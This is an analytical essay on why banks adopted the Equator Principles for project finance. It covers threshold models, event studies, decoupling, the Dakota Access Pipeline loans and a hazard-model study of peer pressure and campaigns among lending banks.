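Suppose the second bank's private benefit is $850,000 instead of $950,000, which raises its threshold from 1 to 2. The first bank joins as before. The second and third banks each expect $850,000 plus $100,000, which is less than the cost, so each waits for the other. The remaining banks don't join either. The average private benefit falls by less than 2 per cent, from $600,000 to $590,000, but membership falls from ten to one.

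In Granovetter's version, 100 people are in a square, with thresholds from 0 to 99, and everyone riots. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person breaks a window while the other 99 watch. Granovetter suggested that newspapers would describe the first group as a "crowd of radicals" and the second as solid citizens with a "demented troublemaker" among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

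The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has joined by round *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Joining stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined. In the second group of banks, joining stops at one-tenth of the group.

Two similar industries can therefore differ widely in adoption. Every firm in one may sign a safety standard while only one firm in the other does, even if the first industry cares no more about safety. Granovetter warned against inferring such a difference in motives from a difference in behavior, and against assuming that people who end up acting alike have come to share a norm. None of the ten banks, for example, changed its views. With evenly spaced thresholds they join one at a time, but if several shared a threshold they would join together,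 and adoption would speed up much as it does in a norm cascade.

The example also shows why meeting can help firms. In the second industry, all ten banks would gain if they joined on the same day, since even the least keen would receive $1.05 million. They are stuck only because each is waiting for others to join first. Persuading either of the two hesitating banks would be enough, because the other would follow and then the rest. The ten founders of the Equator Principles avoided this problem by launching the standard together.

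Real industries are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour in Granovetter's model makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. A bank might sign slightly before its threshold is reached because its chief executive likes the idea, and that could be enough to keep the cascade going. The gain from each new member probably also changes as membership grows. The twentieth signatory adds less distinction than the second, even if it can still share the work. Since nobody can observe thresholds in advance, the model is better at explaining why a cascade might fail than at predicting which one will.

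### What studies of banks found

If self-interest explains adoption, the banks with the most to gain should be the ones that sign. Dam and Scholtens (2008), in *Bankieren met principes*, a Dutch summary of their earlier work, compared signatories with more than fifty other institutions active in project finance. The signatories were much larger, with average assets of $666 billion, against $305 billion for the others, and about 95,000 staff, against 36,000. They were no more profitable. Their return on equity was 12.6 per cent, against 13.8 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

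The size gap fits the argument about reputation that Wright and Rwabizambuga (2006) made for the Equator Principles in *Institutional pressures, corporate reputation and voluntary codes of conduct*. Later researchers cite them for the point that large banks attract more scrutiny from campaigners and the press. A large bank therefore has more to gain from showing that it behaves responsibly. Size could also matter because a large bank can spread the cost of a few specialists over more deals.

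But the signatories also averaged 0.73 on Dam and Scholtens's measure of environmental policy, compared with 0.15 for the other banks. Banks that already took the environment seriously would have found the Principles easy to adopt, and may have agreed with them anyway. Comparing averages cannot show whether a bank signed because it was exposed or because its managers believed in the rules.

Share prices are a more direct test of whether signing pays. Scholtens and Dam ran an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from its usual relation to the market. They found that shareholders did not react negatively when banks announced that they had signed, and concluded that banks use adoption to signal responsible conduct. But the fact that share prices did not fall is weak evidence that banks gained, and they acknowledged that project finance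 may be too small a part of most banks' business for investors to notice.

Eisenbach, Schiereck and colleagues (2014) reported a more favourable result in *Sustainable Project Finance, the Adoption of the Equator Principles and Shareholder Value*. They found that adopters' shares rose more than expected, and took this as support for the idea that signing lowers reputation risk. Adopters also outperformed the project finance market as a whole, especially in market share. Signing may have won them business, but a bank that is expanding in project finance also has more reason to sign.

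In the same study, Eisenbach and colleagues found no evidence that syndicates excluded non-adopters, which bears on Amalric's claim that banks outside the Principles would run short of partners. Contreras and colleagues report that the study also found adopters lent with one another more often than with non-adopters. Signatories therefore seem to have preferred one another as partners without refusing to work with other banks. In the threshold model, each new member then makes joining somewhat more valuable, but a bank that stays out can still do business. The gain from having more partners is therefore a weaker explanation of why less exposed banks joined.

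### Business as the exporter

Self-interest can also spread a standard through politics. In *The Business-Led Globalization of CSR*, Kaplan and Kinderman (2017) studied how corporate social responsibility first spread from the United States to other countries, looking at Venezuela from 1962 to 1967 and Britain from 1977 to 1981. They chose these early cases because companies then faced little outside pressure to take up social responsibility. Activists rarely targeted companies outside the United States, and few international codes existed.

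In both countries, business leaders who felt politically threatened learned the practice through exchanges with American business and set up a national association to promote it. Venezuela's was called Dividendo Voluntario para la Comunidad. The American side took more of the initiative in Venezuela, while local business leaders did in Britain. The British companies took over some of the work of employment policy and tried to encourage enterprise among groups they thought might turn against capitalism.

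Kaplan and Kinderman called such adoption proactive, in contrast to the reactive adoption of a company that gives in to campaigners. Their account gives the wish to avoid hostile laws a larger role than it seems to have had among project lenders. It also shows how an association can organise the effort when no single firm wants to pay for a benefit that all will share. But they chose the two cases as extreme examples and offered them as an addition to explanations based on outside pressure. ABN Amro faced years of protest before any standard existed, so its case looks much more reactive.

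### Why a good reputation is worth money

Someone who thinks norms matter can accept nearly all of this and still ask why a good reputation pays. A boycott over a flooded valley costs a bank money only if some of its customers think flooding the valley was wrong. Wright argued in his thesis that campaigners' power over companies depends partly on the legitimacy of the norms they promote. On this view, self-interest explains how a standard spreads from bank to bank, but someone outside the banks has to hold the norm first.

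Potoski and Prakash come close to agreeing. They treated it as a separate problem that members may keep all their promises and still not be rewarded by the people who were supposed to reward them. In one experiment they describe, women were more likely to buy clothes after learning that the makers had taken part in a programme to reduce water pollution. The information made no difference to men, or to shoppers in outlet stores. Granovetter's model leaves the question open by design, because it starts with people's preferences and does not explain their origin. Either *b* or *s* can include a customer's moral opinion as well as a saving on consultants.

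The reply does not cover every benefit. Villagers who block a road to keep their land can cost a bank money even if they have no opinion about how banks should behave. The reply does cover reputation and most of the case for a level playing field, which the exposed banks wanted because campaigners could do more harm to them than to their rivals. Those benefits may depend on whether a bank's depositors, or the graduates it hopes to hire, believe in the norm. A campaign that persuades them makes signing more valuable to the bank, even if it never persuades a banker.

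## The view that signatures mean little without enforcement

If customers and campaigners reward a bank for signing, the bank can try to collect the reward without changing how it lends. Sceptics of voluntary standards think many firms do this. They accept most of the economic account of why firms join, but conclude from it that a long list of adopters is poor evidence of good conduct unless someone can punish members that break the rules.

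### Signing without changing

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave sociologists the idea of decoupling, or adopting a rule without acting on it. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. When they don't, managers keep them separate from the work and relax internal control.

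For example, a bank might publish an environmental policy and appoint a head of sustainability while still paying its project lenders by the volume of loans they close. The sustainability staff can write honest reports about the policy, and the lenders can ignore them.

Such expectations become more entrenched as more organisations conform, according to *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research. A bank outside the Equator Principles did not have to explain itself when only ten banks had signed, but staying out invites questions once most of its rivals have joined. Even banks with no interest in the rules therefore have a reason to sign, and signing requires little of them.

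A bank can also follow every step and still finance a harmful project. Weber and Acheta (2016) pointed out in *The Equator Principles*, a working paper for the UN Environment Programme, that such financial codes cover process rather than outcomes, and that most carry no consequences for members that don't comply.

Defenders reply that an empty promise may not stay empty, and point to the "moral entrapment" that Haack and colleagues described.

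### Who gains most from a badge

Adverse selection occurs when an offer tends to attract the people its makers least want, as when cheap health insurance attracts mostly sick people. Suppose a bank with a bad lending record has a 50% chance of facing a campaign that would cost it $50 million, and a bank with a good record has a 10% chance. If signing halves each bank's chance, signing is worth $12.5 million to the first bank and $2.5 million to the second.

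Suppose also that complying would cost the bad bank $20 million in lost deals and the good bank $1 million. Only the good bank joins if somebody enforces the rules, but both join if nobody does, and the bad bank gains five times as much from the badge. As more banks like it sign up, campaigners learn to discount the badge. If signing then reduces the chance of a campaign by only a tenth, the good bank gains $500,000 from signing but loses $1 million by complying, so it has reason to leave or stop complying. The bad bank still gains $2.5 million at almost no cost.

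*Banking on Responsibility* reported that some banks had not joined because they thought the Principles merely continued business as usual, and they did not want to look like hypocrites. Dam and Scholtens found that signatories scored much higher than other banks on environmental policy. That counts against the idea that the worst banks rushed to join, though a bank that joined without changing its practices would also have a written policy.

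A free rider enjoys the benefits of a standard without bearing its costs. Suppose a standard's reputation is worth $10 million a year to each member when all members comply, and loses value in proportion to the number who stop. Complying costs each member $4 million a year. If there are two members, a bank that quietly stops complying halves the value of the reputation, losing $5 million to save $4 million. If there are ten, it loses only $1 million to save the same amount. With 126 members, as the Equator Principles have now, it would lose about $80,000. Every member faces a similar choice, and if they all stop complying, the reputation becomes worthless.

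This arithmetic depends on outsiders being unable to tell which member broke the rules. If they can tell, the offending bank bears much more of the loss itself. Much of the argument between the banks and their critics has therefore been about disclosure.

### Keeping the law away

Sceptics also suspect industries of adopting standards to forestall laws. Suppose an industry faces a 50% chance of a law that would cost it $10 million, an expected cost of $5 million. A voluntary measure that costs $3 million and removes that risk would save the industry $2 million on average. If the measure only cut the chance to 25%, it would reduce the expected cost of the law by $2.5 million, which is less than the measure costs, so the industry would do better to wait.

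Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how firms can prevent a law by voluntarily doing enough that consumers no longer find it worth the time and money to campaign for one. Suppose a law would be worth $8 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost $4 million. People would campaign, for a net gain of $4 million. But if firms first make improvements worth $5 million, the law would add only $3 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so people would not campaign.

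Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat and found that firms reduced their releases as the threat grew.

In the example, the public ends up with $5 million instead of $4 million, so firms can forestall a law without cheating the public. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which voluntary action leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. But the improvements have to be real. If the public believes they are worth $5 million and they are worth only $1 million, people have given up a net gain of $4 million for $1 million. The people harmed must also be able to campaign for the law, and villagers beside a dam have little influence over how another country regulates its banks.

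### What campaigners asked for in 2003

The *Collevecchio Declaration on Financial Institutions and Sustainability* says that voluntary measures "alone are not sufficient" and asks financial institutions to support regulation. More than 200 organisations endorsed it. It lists six commitments: sustainability, doing no harm, responsibility, accountability, transparency, and sustainable markets and governance. An accompanying guide turned these into practical steps. The table compares the main steps with what the banks agreed to.

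| Subject | What campaigners asked for | The Principles in 2003 | The Principles now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All lending, investing, underwriting and advising | Loans to projects costing $50 million or more | Projects costing $10 million or more, with some corporate loans, advice and refinancing |
| Screening | Sort deals by sensitivity, then consult and monitor | Largely granted | Kept and extended |
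| Standards | Best practice for each sector, including no-go zones | IFC's safeguard policies in poorer countries | IFC's Performance Standards, or mainly national law in designated countries |
| Communities | A right to "say no" | Consultation | Consultation, with consent in some cases involving Indigenous peoples |
| Disclosure | Prompt information on companies and significant deals | No public reporting | Yearly totals, and project names if clients agree |
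| Law | Active support for regulation | No commitment | No commitment |

Among other things, campaigners wanted banks to support debt relief for poor countries, avoid misusing tax havens and link staff bonuses to sustainability targets. A standard for project loans could not have settled most of these demands, but the banks also refused demands that did concern projects. They agreed to examine their clients more closely but kept the final decision for themselves.

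### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries oil 1,172 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes within 500 feet of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation and crosses under the Missouri River just upstream of the tribe's drinking water supply. On 27 July 2016 the tribe sued the US Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for permits on the route. Six days later, according to BankTrack, 17 banks signed a $2.5 billion loan for the pipeline and a connecting one. The four lead banks, Citi, Mizuho, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ and TD Bank, had all adopted the Equator Principles.

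Probably 14 of the 17 lenders to the Dakota Access Pipeline had adopted the Equator Principles, though critics often say 13. First Peoples Worldwide's *Outcome Document on Draft Text of the Equator Principles IV* (2019) repeated the figure of 13, citing a *New York Times* article of 7 November 2016. BankTrack's *An open letter to the Equator Principles Association* (2016), published the same day as the article, named the 13, drawing on a company filing with the US financial regulator and on Bloomberg data. Cultural Survival's *Global call on banks to halt loan to Dakota Access Pipeline* (2016) reproduced a second open letter, which named all 17 lenders. Greep (2020), in the BankTrack report *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks*, added Norway's DNB to the adopters; DNB had itself disclosed the loan under the Principles. Only BayernLB, ICBC and SunTrust had not adopted them.

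The UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples said in September 2016 that during planning the tribe had no access to information and was left out of consultations. At the protest camp, police and private guards used attack dogs, rubber bullets and, in freezing weather, water cannon.

The banks said they had followed the Principles (Hermes, *Raising the bar*, 2018), and they had an arguable case. The United States is a designated country, so the main test was American law. In *Social Cost and Material Loss* (2020), Fredericks, Meaney and colleagues strongly criticized the project but accepted that it had met the bare legal minimum of due diligence.

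The lenders then hired the law firm Foley Hoag to compare American law with international practice. The firm's *Good Practice for Managing the Social Impacts of Oil Pipelines* found that American law gave less detail about what counts as consultation and required consultation or consent in far fewer situations. Outside recognised tribal land, federal law almost never required a tribe's consent. IFC's standards, which applied to a copper mine in Peru but not to a pipeline in North Dakota, were stricter. They call for consent when a project would significantly affect Indigenous cultural heritage, wherever that heritage lies.

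Greep disagreed with the banks and called the lack of consent a clear breach of the Principles. The tribe had nowhere to take that argument, because the Principles have no body that hears complaints against a bank. If the banks were right, though, the rule itself was too weak, and better enforcement would not have helped the tribe.

Customers and campaigners punished the banks that financed the Dakota Access Pipeline. First Peoples Worldwide put the losses from closed accounts at nearly $4.4 billion. ING sold its share of the loan in March 2017, and DNB and BNP Paribas also got out, but the pipeline still opened that year.

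### Can critics tighten a weak standard?

Defenders of the Principles can point to a letter from May 2017, in which ten European adopters, six of them lenders to the pipeline, asked the others to stop assuming that projects in rich countries need less scrutiny. The ten banks also wanted more power to deal with breaches. BankTrack's *Ten Equator banks demand decisive action on Indigenous peoples following DAPL debacle* noted that none of the pipeline's four lead banks had signed.

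EP4, the revision that followed, softened the distinction between designated and other countries but kept it. In WECAN's *With New Equator Principles, Banks Fail to Act on Climate* (2020), BankTrack's director, Johan Frijns, called the text "hardly distinguishable" from the 2013 version. That was harsh, since EP4 added assessments of climate and human rights risks, but it made only a small change to the rule that had mattered at Standing Rock.

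The defenders' case is stronger over a longer period. BankTrack's *Unproven Principles* (2005) reported that six banks were already applying the Principles to some smaller projects or corporate loans, and a year later the revised text lowered the project-size threshold for all signatories. It also criticised BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Sumitomo Mitsui for not joining. All three later joined, but they also lent to the Dakota Access pipeline.

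The 2013 rule on naming projects let critics check individual projects. Greep described a BankTrack study of 37 high-impact projects that banks had financed in 2017 and 2018. BankTrack looked for evidence of community consultation and of a complaints channel. For 24 projects it could not find evidence of at least one of the two, and for 16 of those it found evidence of neither. BankTrack accepted that some of these processes might exist. Several banks insisted that they did but would not provide evidence, in some cases citing client confidentiality. The study therefore shows that outsiders can verify little, but it only suggests how often banks broke the rules.

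Greep then examined nine projects in more depth, including Dakota Access. In seven, the developers had not given affected people adequate assessment documents. Some projects had complaints channels that did not reach the people they were meant for. The developer of the Trans Adriatic gas pipeline recorded 663 complaints in Albania by the end of 2018, but campaigners who visited more than 60 villages there in 2016 had found that few people knew of the channel.

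BankTrack acknowledged that it could do this kind of research only because banks now had to name projects. In 2020 it built a searchable database of those names. The association launched its own in November 2021, and BankTrack (2021) counted that launch as a success. The public promise gave critics something to measure banks against, as defenders had said it would, and critics used it to obtain a little more disclosure.

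Critics have had much less success in gaining power over the banks. Greep asked the association to remove members that persistently broke the rules and to set up a central body for complaints. The association had agreed in 2019 to consider such a body, but its chair has since said it will not happen, according to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026). Successive revisions have increased the requirements on clients and the amount banks must publish, but have not given anyone outside the banks the means to enforce the rules.

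### The shadow of hierarchy

Even sceptics expect voluntary standards to bind firms when government power backs them. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", an idea associated with the German scholar Fritz Scharpf, where hierarchy means a government's power to decide by command. The government may never use that power, but firms keep to their own agreement because they expect officials to impose something worse if it fails.

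Suppose again that the voluntary measure costs an industry $3 million and the law would cost it $10 million. The industry gains by keeping the measure as long as dropping it would raise the chance of the law by more than 30 percentage points. But if the measure forestalls the law so successfully that legislators lose interest for good, the industry can drop the measure without making the law more likely, and save $3 million.

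The theory is discouraging for project finance in poor countries, because a government too weak to regulate a mine is usually too weak to threaten the mine's lenders. The threat is therefore weakest where villagers most need protection. Courts do enforce the client's loan covenants, but not the bank's own promise to the public.

The federal government did not reliably help the Standing Rock Sioux either. The Army refused permission for the river crossing in December 2016, then granted it in February 2017, after a change of president. In March 2020 a federal court ordered a full environmental review, but by then the pipeline had been carrying oil for almost three years. Defenders of voluntary standards can fairly say that American law was part of the problem. If the banks had applied IFC's standards in North Dakota as they would have in Peru, the tribe would probably have had a stronger say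 than federal law gave it.

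## Whether adoption of the Equator Principles cascaded, and what moved the banks that joined

If the Equator Principles spread the way Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms spread among states, banks should have joined faster once enough others had joined. Contreras and colleagues counted how many lead arrangers of project loans joined each year from 2003 to 2014.

| Year | Banks that joined | Total so far |
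|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 14 |
| 2004 | 4 | 18 |
| 2005 | 4 | 22 |
| 2006 | 6 | 28 |
| 2007 | 7 | 35 |
| 2008 | 5 | 40 |
| 2009 | 7 | 47 |
| 2010 | 3 | 50 |
| 2011 | 4 | 54 |
| 2012 | 1 | 55 |
| 2013 | 4 | 59 |
| 2014 | 1 | 60 |

More banks joined in the first year than in any later one. Four a year signed in 2004 and 2005 and about six a year between 2006 and 2009, but after 2009 the average fell below three. Contreras and colleagues saw no sign that adoption had gathered momentum and thought it had, if anything, lost it after 2009.

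Their count omits 17 adopters that arranged all their loans alone, dealt in project bonds, or joined syndicates without leading them. Growth in the full list of signatories did not speed up either. The list had ten names in June 2003 and 31 at some point in 2005. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer's *The structuration of issue-based fields* gives a figure of 60 for June 2008. The list reached 92 by early 2018 and now has 126. Net of departures, it grew by about ten names a year for its first five years and has grown by three or four a year since.

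### A third of the banks or a third of the loans

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of the group has accepted it. Contreras and colleagues found 761 lead arrangers in the period they studied, so the 60 that signed the Principles made up 8 per cent. A third would have been 254 banks, which would have taken another 75 years to reach at the pace of 2010 to 2014.

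But 761 banks is a generous count of the industry, because it includes any bank that led even one project loan in twelve years. The 3,845 loans in the data had an average of 2.26 lead arrangers each, so the average bank led less than one loan a year, while Royal Bank of Scotland led 64 in 2008.

The answer is very different if adoption is measured by share of lending instead of number of banks. The ten founders had about 30 per cent of the syndicated project loan market in 2002 by IFC's figures, and more than a third by IJGlobal's. By early 2004, 21 commercial banks had signed, and IFC reported that they had arranged nearly 80 per cent of the market in 2003. Wright put the adopters' share at over 85 per cent in 2008.

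These shares are only roughly comparable, because they cover different years and a bank's share varies with the deals it wins. Some of the figures probably count a whole loan when only one of its arrangers has adopted the Principles. For developing countries alone, Wright cites more than 90 per cent of project debt in the first half of 2006, while O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer cite 71 per cent for emerging markets in 2007. Still, no plausible correction would bring the adopters' share of lending close to 8 per cent.

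Measured by number of banks, adoption did not cascade, since a small group signed together and others joined gradually. The term fits better when adoption is measured by share of lending. The adopters already had about a third of the market on launch day and had around four-fifths of it within a year, after which few large lenders in Europe and North America remained to join. The yearly counts cannot show whether there was a cascade, because adoption slows whether a cascade has failed or finished.

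The 85 per cent figure is the better measure of whether a mining company could avoid the rules, because the company needs money. Hundreds of small banks outside the Principles would help it only if they could raise enough between them, which they probably could. Project loans averaged about $161 billion a year in the data that Contreras and colleagues used, so if adopters held 85 per cent of a market that size, other lenders would still provide about $24 billion a year. The 8 per cent figure, which counts banks, is the better measure of whether bankers in general had come to see the rules as normal.

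The first-year jump in market share may not have been a cascade in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense either, in which states join because others have joined. At least 17 banks had already attended the drafting meeting in Düsseldorf. On launch day, an IFC spokeswoman named three more banks she expected to sign, and Chris Beale of Citigroup told IJGlobal that he hoped for six more within four to six weeks and predicted 25 to 30 in total by June 2004. *Environment and social issues in project financing*, a client note from the law firm CMS, soon listed seven new names, including HSBC, ING and Standard Chartered. Some of these banks may have decided to join before June and taken longer to get approval. Others clearly hesitated, since ING was the only one of the spokeswoman's three among the 21 banks on IFC's list the following year.

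Beale's forecast was about right, going by Amalric's count of fifteen banks joining in the first year, but it was also partly a plan. According to Wright, the four drafting banks thought they needed at least ten banks for a critical mass, and a month before the launch they could only hope to reach that number. The drafters agreed to exempt projects under $50 million because some banks would not join otherwise. The founders were trying to start above the tipping point, wherever it was, so that no bank would have to wait for others to join. Under the threshold model, hesitant firms should do this if they can talk to each other.

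### How to look for influence between banks

Totals cannot show why a particular bank signed, so Contreras and colleagues looked for clues in whom each bank had worked with. They took every pair of lead arrangers that had led a loan together and recorded it once for each year it appeared in the data, which gave them 18,729 observations of 12,544 pairs. In each observation, one bank is deciding whether to sign and the other is its partner.

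They then fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. Here the event is signing the Principles. The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the rate at which banks that have not yet signed do so in year *t*:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁·peer pressure + *β*₂·susceptibility + *β*₃·external pressure + *β*₄·controls)

The baseline, *h*₀(*t*), is the same for every bank and can vary freely from year to year. The rest of the formula raises or lowers the rate for a particular bank. Researchers usually report the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means a signing rate 10 per cent higher, and 0.90 means 10 per cent lower. The method suits the Principles because most banks never signed, and researchers do not have to guess when those banks would have signed.

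Two of the measures come from shared loans. Suppose bank A has signed and bank B has not. Over the past five years A led 20 loans and B led five, and both totals include four loans they led together. B co-led 20 per cent of A's loans, and A co-led 80 per cent of B's.

Contreras and colleagues called the first figure peer pressure, because an adopter gains most when a partner that shares many of its loans also signs. They called the second figure susceptibility, because B often sees the Principles applied and may worry about losing A to another adopter. Both figures are zero if A has not signed.

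The third measure, external pressure, is based on BankTrack's public list of "dodgy deals", projects that the campaigners consider harmful. The researchers noted whether a bank had financed a listed project in the previous year, then tested whether the effect depended on the bank's share of the project loan market. They also controlled for the bank's home region and the size of the whole market.

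In this study, "peer pressure" is the researchers' name for a share of loans that they theorized would lead banks to press one another. They did not observe any bank doing so.

The free baseline also limits how well the study can test for a norm cascade. If bankers everywhere had come to feel by 2006 that respectable lenders sign the Principles, all the banks would have become more likely to join at once, and *h*₀(*t*) would have absorbed the change. The study can detect influence between particular partners but would miss a general shift in what bankers expected of each other, which is closer to what Finnemore and Sikkink meant by a cascade.

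### Pressure from partners

Banks at the 90th percentile of peer pressure were 33 per cent more likely to sign the Equator Principles than banks at the 10th. At the 90th percentile, the bank accounted for 16.7 per cent of its partner's loans, compared with 1.0 per cent at the 10th.

The published ratios give almost the same figure. For each percentage point, Contreras and colleagues found a ratio of 1.015 when the partner had signed, on top of a ratio of 1.004 that applied whether it had signed or not. Multiplying the two gives about 1.019, and compounding that over 15.7 points gives

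(1.015 × 1.004)^15.7 ≈ 1.34

or 34 per cent. Rounding in the published ratios could account for the missing point.

The part of the figure that depends on the partner's signature is about 26 per cent, and only this part concerns the Principles. A bank that mattered a lot to its partner joined about 6 per cent faster even if the partner had not signed, perhaps because such banks are busier and better known.

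Contreras and colleagues also plotted the results over twelve years and described them as adoption rates of 55 per cent for banks under strong pressure and 40 per cent for banks under weak pressure. These figures are cumulative hazards, which are sums of the yearly rates and can exceed 100 per cent. The probability of having signed is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard. Converting the figures gives 42 per cent and 33 per cent, which reduces the gap from 15 points to nine.

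Even those probabilities are far higher than the 8 per cent of lead arrangers that signed, because each observation is a pair of banks. A bank with thirty partners in a year appears thirty times, so large and well-connected banks dominate the averages. The researchers adjusted their margins of error for this repetition, but the percentages still describe the typical partnership, not the typical bank. At least half of the loans had only one lead arranger and so contributed no pairs.

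A more serious difficulty is that banks choose their partners. Two Dutch banks that often lend together probably have similar clients, their managers probably read the same newspapers, and the same campaigners may be targeting both. If one signs and the other follows a year later, the first may have persuaded the second, or both may have responded to the same thing at different speeds. Controlling for eight world regions removes some of this problem, and measuring the partnerships a year before the decision helps a little more, but neither can rule out a shared cause.

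For about half of the observations, Contreras and colleagues had the banks' accounts and could control for size. In this sample, the 34 per cent effect falls to about 22 per cent with the original controls, and to about 15 per cent after controlling for total assets. When they measured size by equity instead, the part of the effect that depended on the partner's signature could easily have been chance. Size itself made more difference. Among banks without a listed project, a bank with twice the assets of another joined at a rate about 50 per cent higher.

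The remaining peer effect best fits the economic view. It is measured by how much the adopter depends on the bank that has not signed, and that dependence should matter if adopters want help with the checks. If banks had joined because they admired their partners, the founders should have had more influence than later adopters, since Finnemore and Sikkink thought that norms held by prominent states spread more easily. But Contreras and colleagues found that the ratio for peer pressure was 1.014 for the first 14 adopters and 1.015 for the rest, so later adopters had about as much influence as early ones such as Citigroup and Barclays.

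### Banks that relied on one partner

Contreras and colleagues found that banks that relied heavily on an adopter were slower to sign than banks that relied on one only a little, the opposite of what they had expected. After twelve years, the cumulative hazard of signing was about 30 per cent for the first group and 65 per cent for the second, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 26 and 48 per cent.

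Their explanation is that a bank can learn the practice without signing, by working on one Equator loan after another. It remains a good partner for adopters and can still lend to non-compliant projects with other partners. On this account, some holdouts were unusual free riders, because they did the work when a partner insisted on it.

That may well have happened, but it cannot be the main reason for the pattern, because banks that relied heavily on a partner that had not signed were also slow to join, and such a partner had no Equator procedures to teach. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of reliance cut the rate of joining by about 77 per cent when the partner had not signed, compared with about 58 per cent when it had.

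A simpler explanation is that a bank that leads very few loans tends to lead most of them with the same few partners. Adopters shared about 3.5 per cent of their loans with the average partner, compared with 7.5 per cent for other banks, and they led about twice as many loans. So reliance on one partner largely indicates that a bank led few loans, and such banks had little reason to sign. Among banks in the same position, those whose main partner had signed were somewhat more likely to join. In that sense the data supported the researchers' hypothesis, although banks that relied more on an adopter were less likely to sign overall.

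The result suggests that contact with adopters is not enough to spread a standard. Most of the banks that shared loans with adopters had ample opportunity to learn what the Principles required, but did not sign. They may still have lent carefully, since the adopter's rules covered the loans they shared. The number of signatures may therefore understate how far the practice spread, though it can also overstate the spread among signatories if some signed without changing how they lent (decoupling).

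### What campaigns did

For a bank with an average market share, financing a project on BankTrack's list raised the rate of signing the Principles in the following year by 67 per cent. The first and second views both predict such an effect. Finnemore and Sikkink would say that outsiders censured the bank until it conformed, while an economist would say that the bank signed to protect its reputation.

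Amalric's arithmetic implies that a campaign costs a well-known bank far more than an obscure one, so the biggest banks should give in first. Contreras and colleagues expected this too, but again found the reverse. Each extra percentage point of market share multiplied the campaign effect, measured as a ratio of signing rates, by 0.628. The average bank had about 0.5 per cent of the market. For a bank with 1.5 per cent, a listed project raised the rate of signing by only about 5 per cent, and somewhere above 1.6 per cent it began to lower the rate.

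Large banks adopted the Principles more readily than small ones. Among banks without a listed project, each extra percentage point of market share was associated with a rate of joining about 42 per cent higher. But being on the list did not seem to be what prompted large banks to join. To explain this, the researchers suggested that large banks already had good reputations in the market and would have had to turn away more business.

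It seems at least as likely that the study missed an effect on big banks because its data begin in 2003, after the campaigns that moved Citigroup and ABN Amro. If the big banks that cared most about campaigns were among the first to sign, those still outside in 2005 or 2006 were the ones that cared least, and a study of those years would find that campaigns do not work on big banks. Large lenders also finance so many projects that they may be on the list in most years, which makes it hard to tell what difference being listed makes.

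The exact figure of 67 per cent is also unreliable. In the half of the data that includes banks' accounts, the same calculation gives 30 per cent, which could be due to chance. Contreras and colleagues ran five further versions that controlled for profit or size, and only one showed a clear effect of being listed for the average bank. The effect was in the same direction every time, so campaigns probably did push some banks to sign.

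Geography provides a rough check on Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, in which early adopters need pressure at home and late ones do not. Of the 14 banks that joined in 2003, 12 came from Western Europe or North America, where campaigners were strongest, compared with 28 of the 46 that joined later. The other later adopters included six African banks, four of which signed in 2009, but no bank from Eastern Europe joined in this period, even though 25 lead arrangers financed projects there. Adoption therefore spread beyond the places where campaigners were strongest, which mildly supports the first view. But the same thing would happen if banks elsewhere wanted to work with European lenders, and the regional figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

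### What the bankers said

Between 2006 and 2008, O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer carried out 28 interviews, mostly with campaigners and with bankers at ten institutions that had signed the Principles. Four of the ten had helped to launch the Principles, three had joined between June and October 2003, and three between late 2005 and September 2007. They did not interview any bank that had not joined, so their evidence can show what adopters believed about joining but not why other banks stayed out. Most of the bankers worked in environmental risk or sustainability, which gave them an interest in describing the Principles as important.

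The four drafting banks all acknowledged that campaigns had made them look harder at their project lending. A Dutch banker who had run project finance worldwide said they had also worried about losing business to competitors. His answer was to recruit the right banks, because any loan that one of them led would then have to comply, and a bank outside the Principles would find it harder to put together one that didn't comply. A British banker spoke of levelling the playing field. This reasoning about competition closely matches the economic view that Amalric had set out as an outsider, though the pressure that prompted it came from campaigners who thought the banks were doing wrong.

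The other six founders gave a different account. A banker at an Australian one recalled thinking that "if the big boys are in there" then it had to be serious. Banks that joined later in 2003 also cited the standing of existing members, along with the convenience of a common method. This evidence fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account of prestige better than the loan data did. The two may differ because the founders' names mattered in the first few months, when nobody knew whether the Principles would last, but stopped mattering once there was a long list of members. However, the bankers were recalling decisions made about four years earlier, and joining a serious initiative is a more flattering reason to give than fear of being left out.

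Several people said that undemanding rules had made joining easier. One British banker said that if the founders had insisted on formal governance and some kind of accreditation, they would "still have been debating it" and more banks would have been wary. This supports both Haack and colleagues' argument that easy entry brought in banks that critics could later hold to their word and the sceptics' complaint that banks signed because signing committed them to so little.

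When the late adopters were deciding whether to join, people in the industry were saying that adopters arranged over 70 per cent of project finance deals. A French banker told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that his bank saw no reason to stay out because it already had the necessary procedures. IFC and other banks had been encouraging its senior managers to join. The bank's own project lenders, when consulted, said they had already asked for adoption because "the market is asking for it". A bank that wanted to share a loan with other banks now had to consider the Principles. A Belgian-Dutch adopter said it could also call other members for advice.

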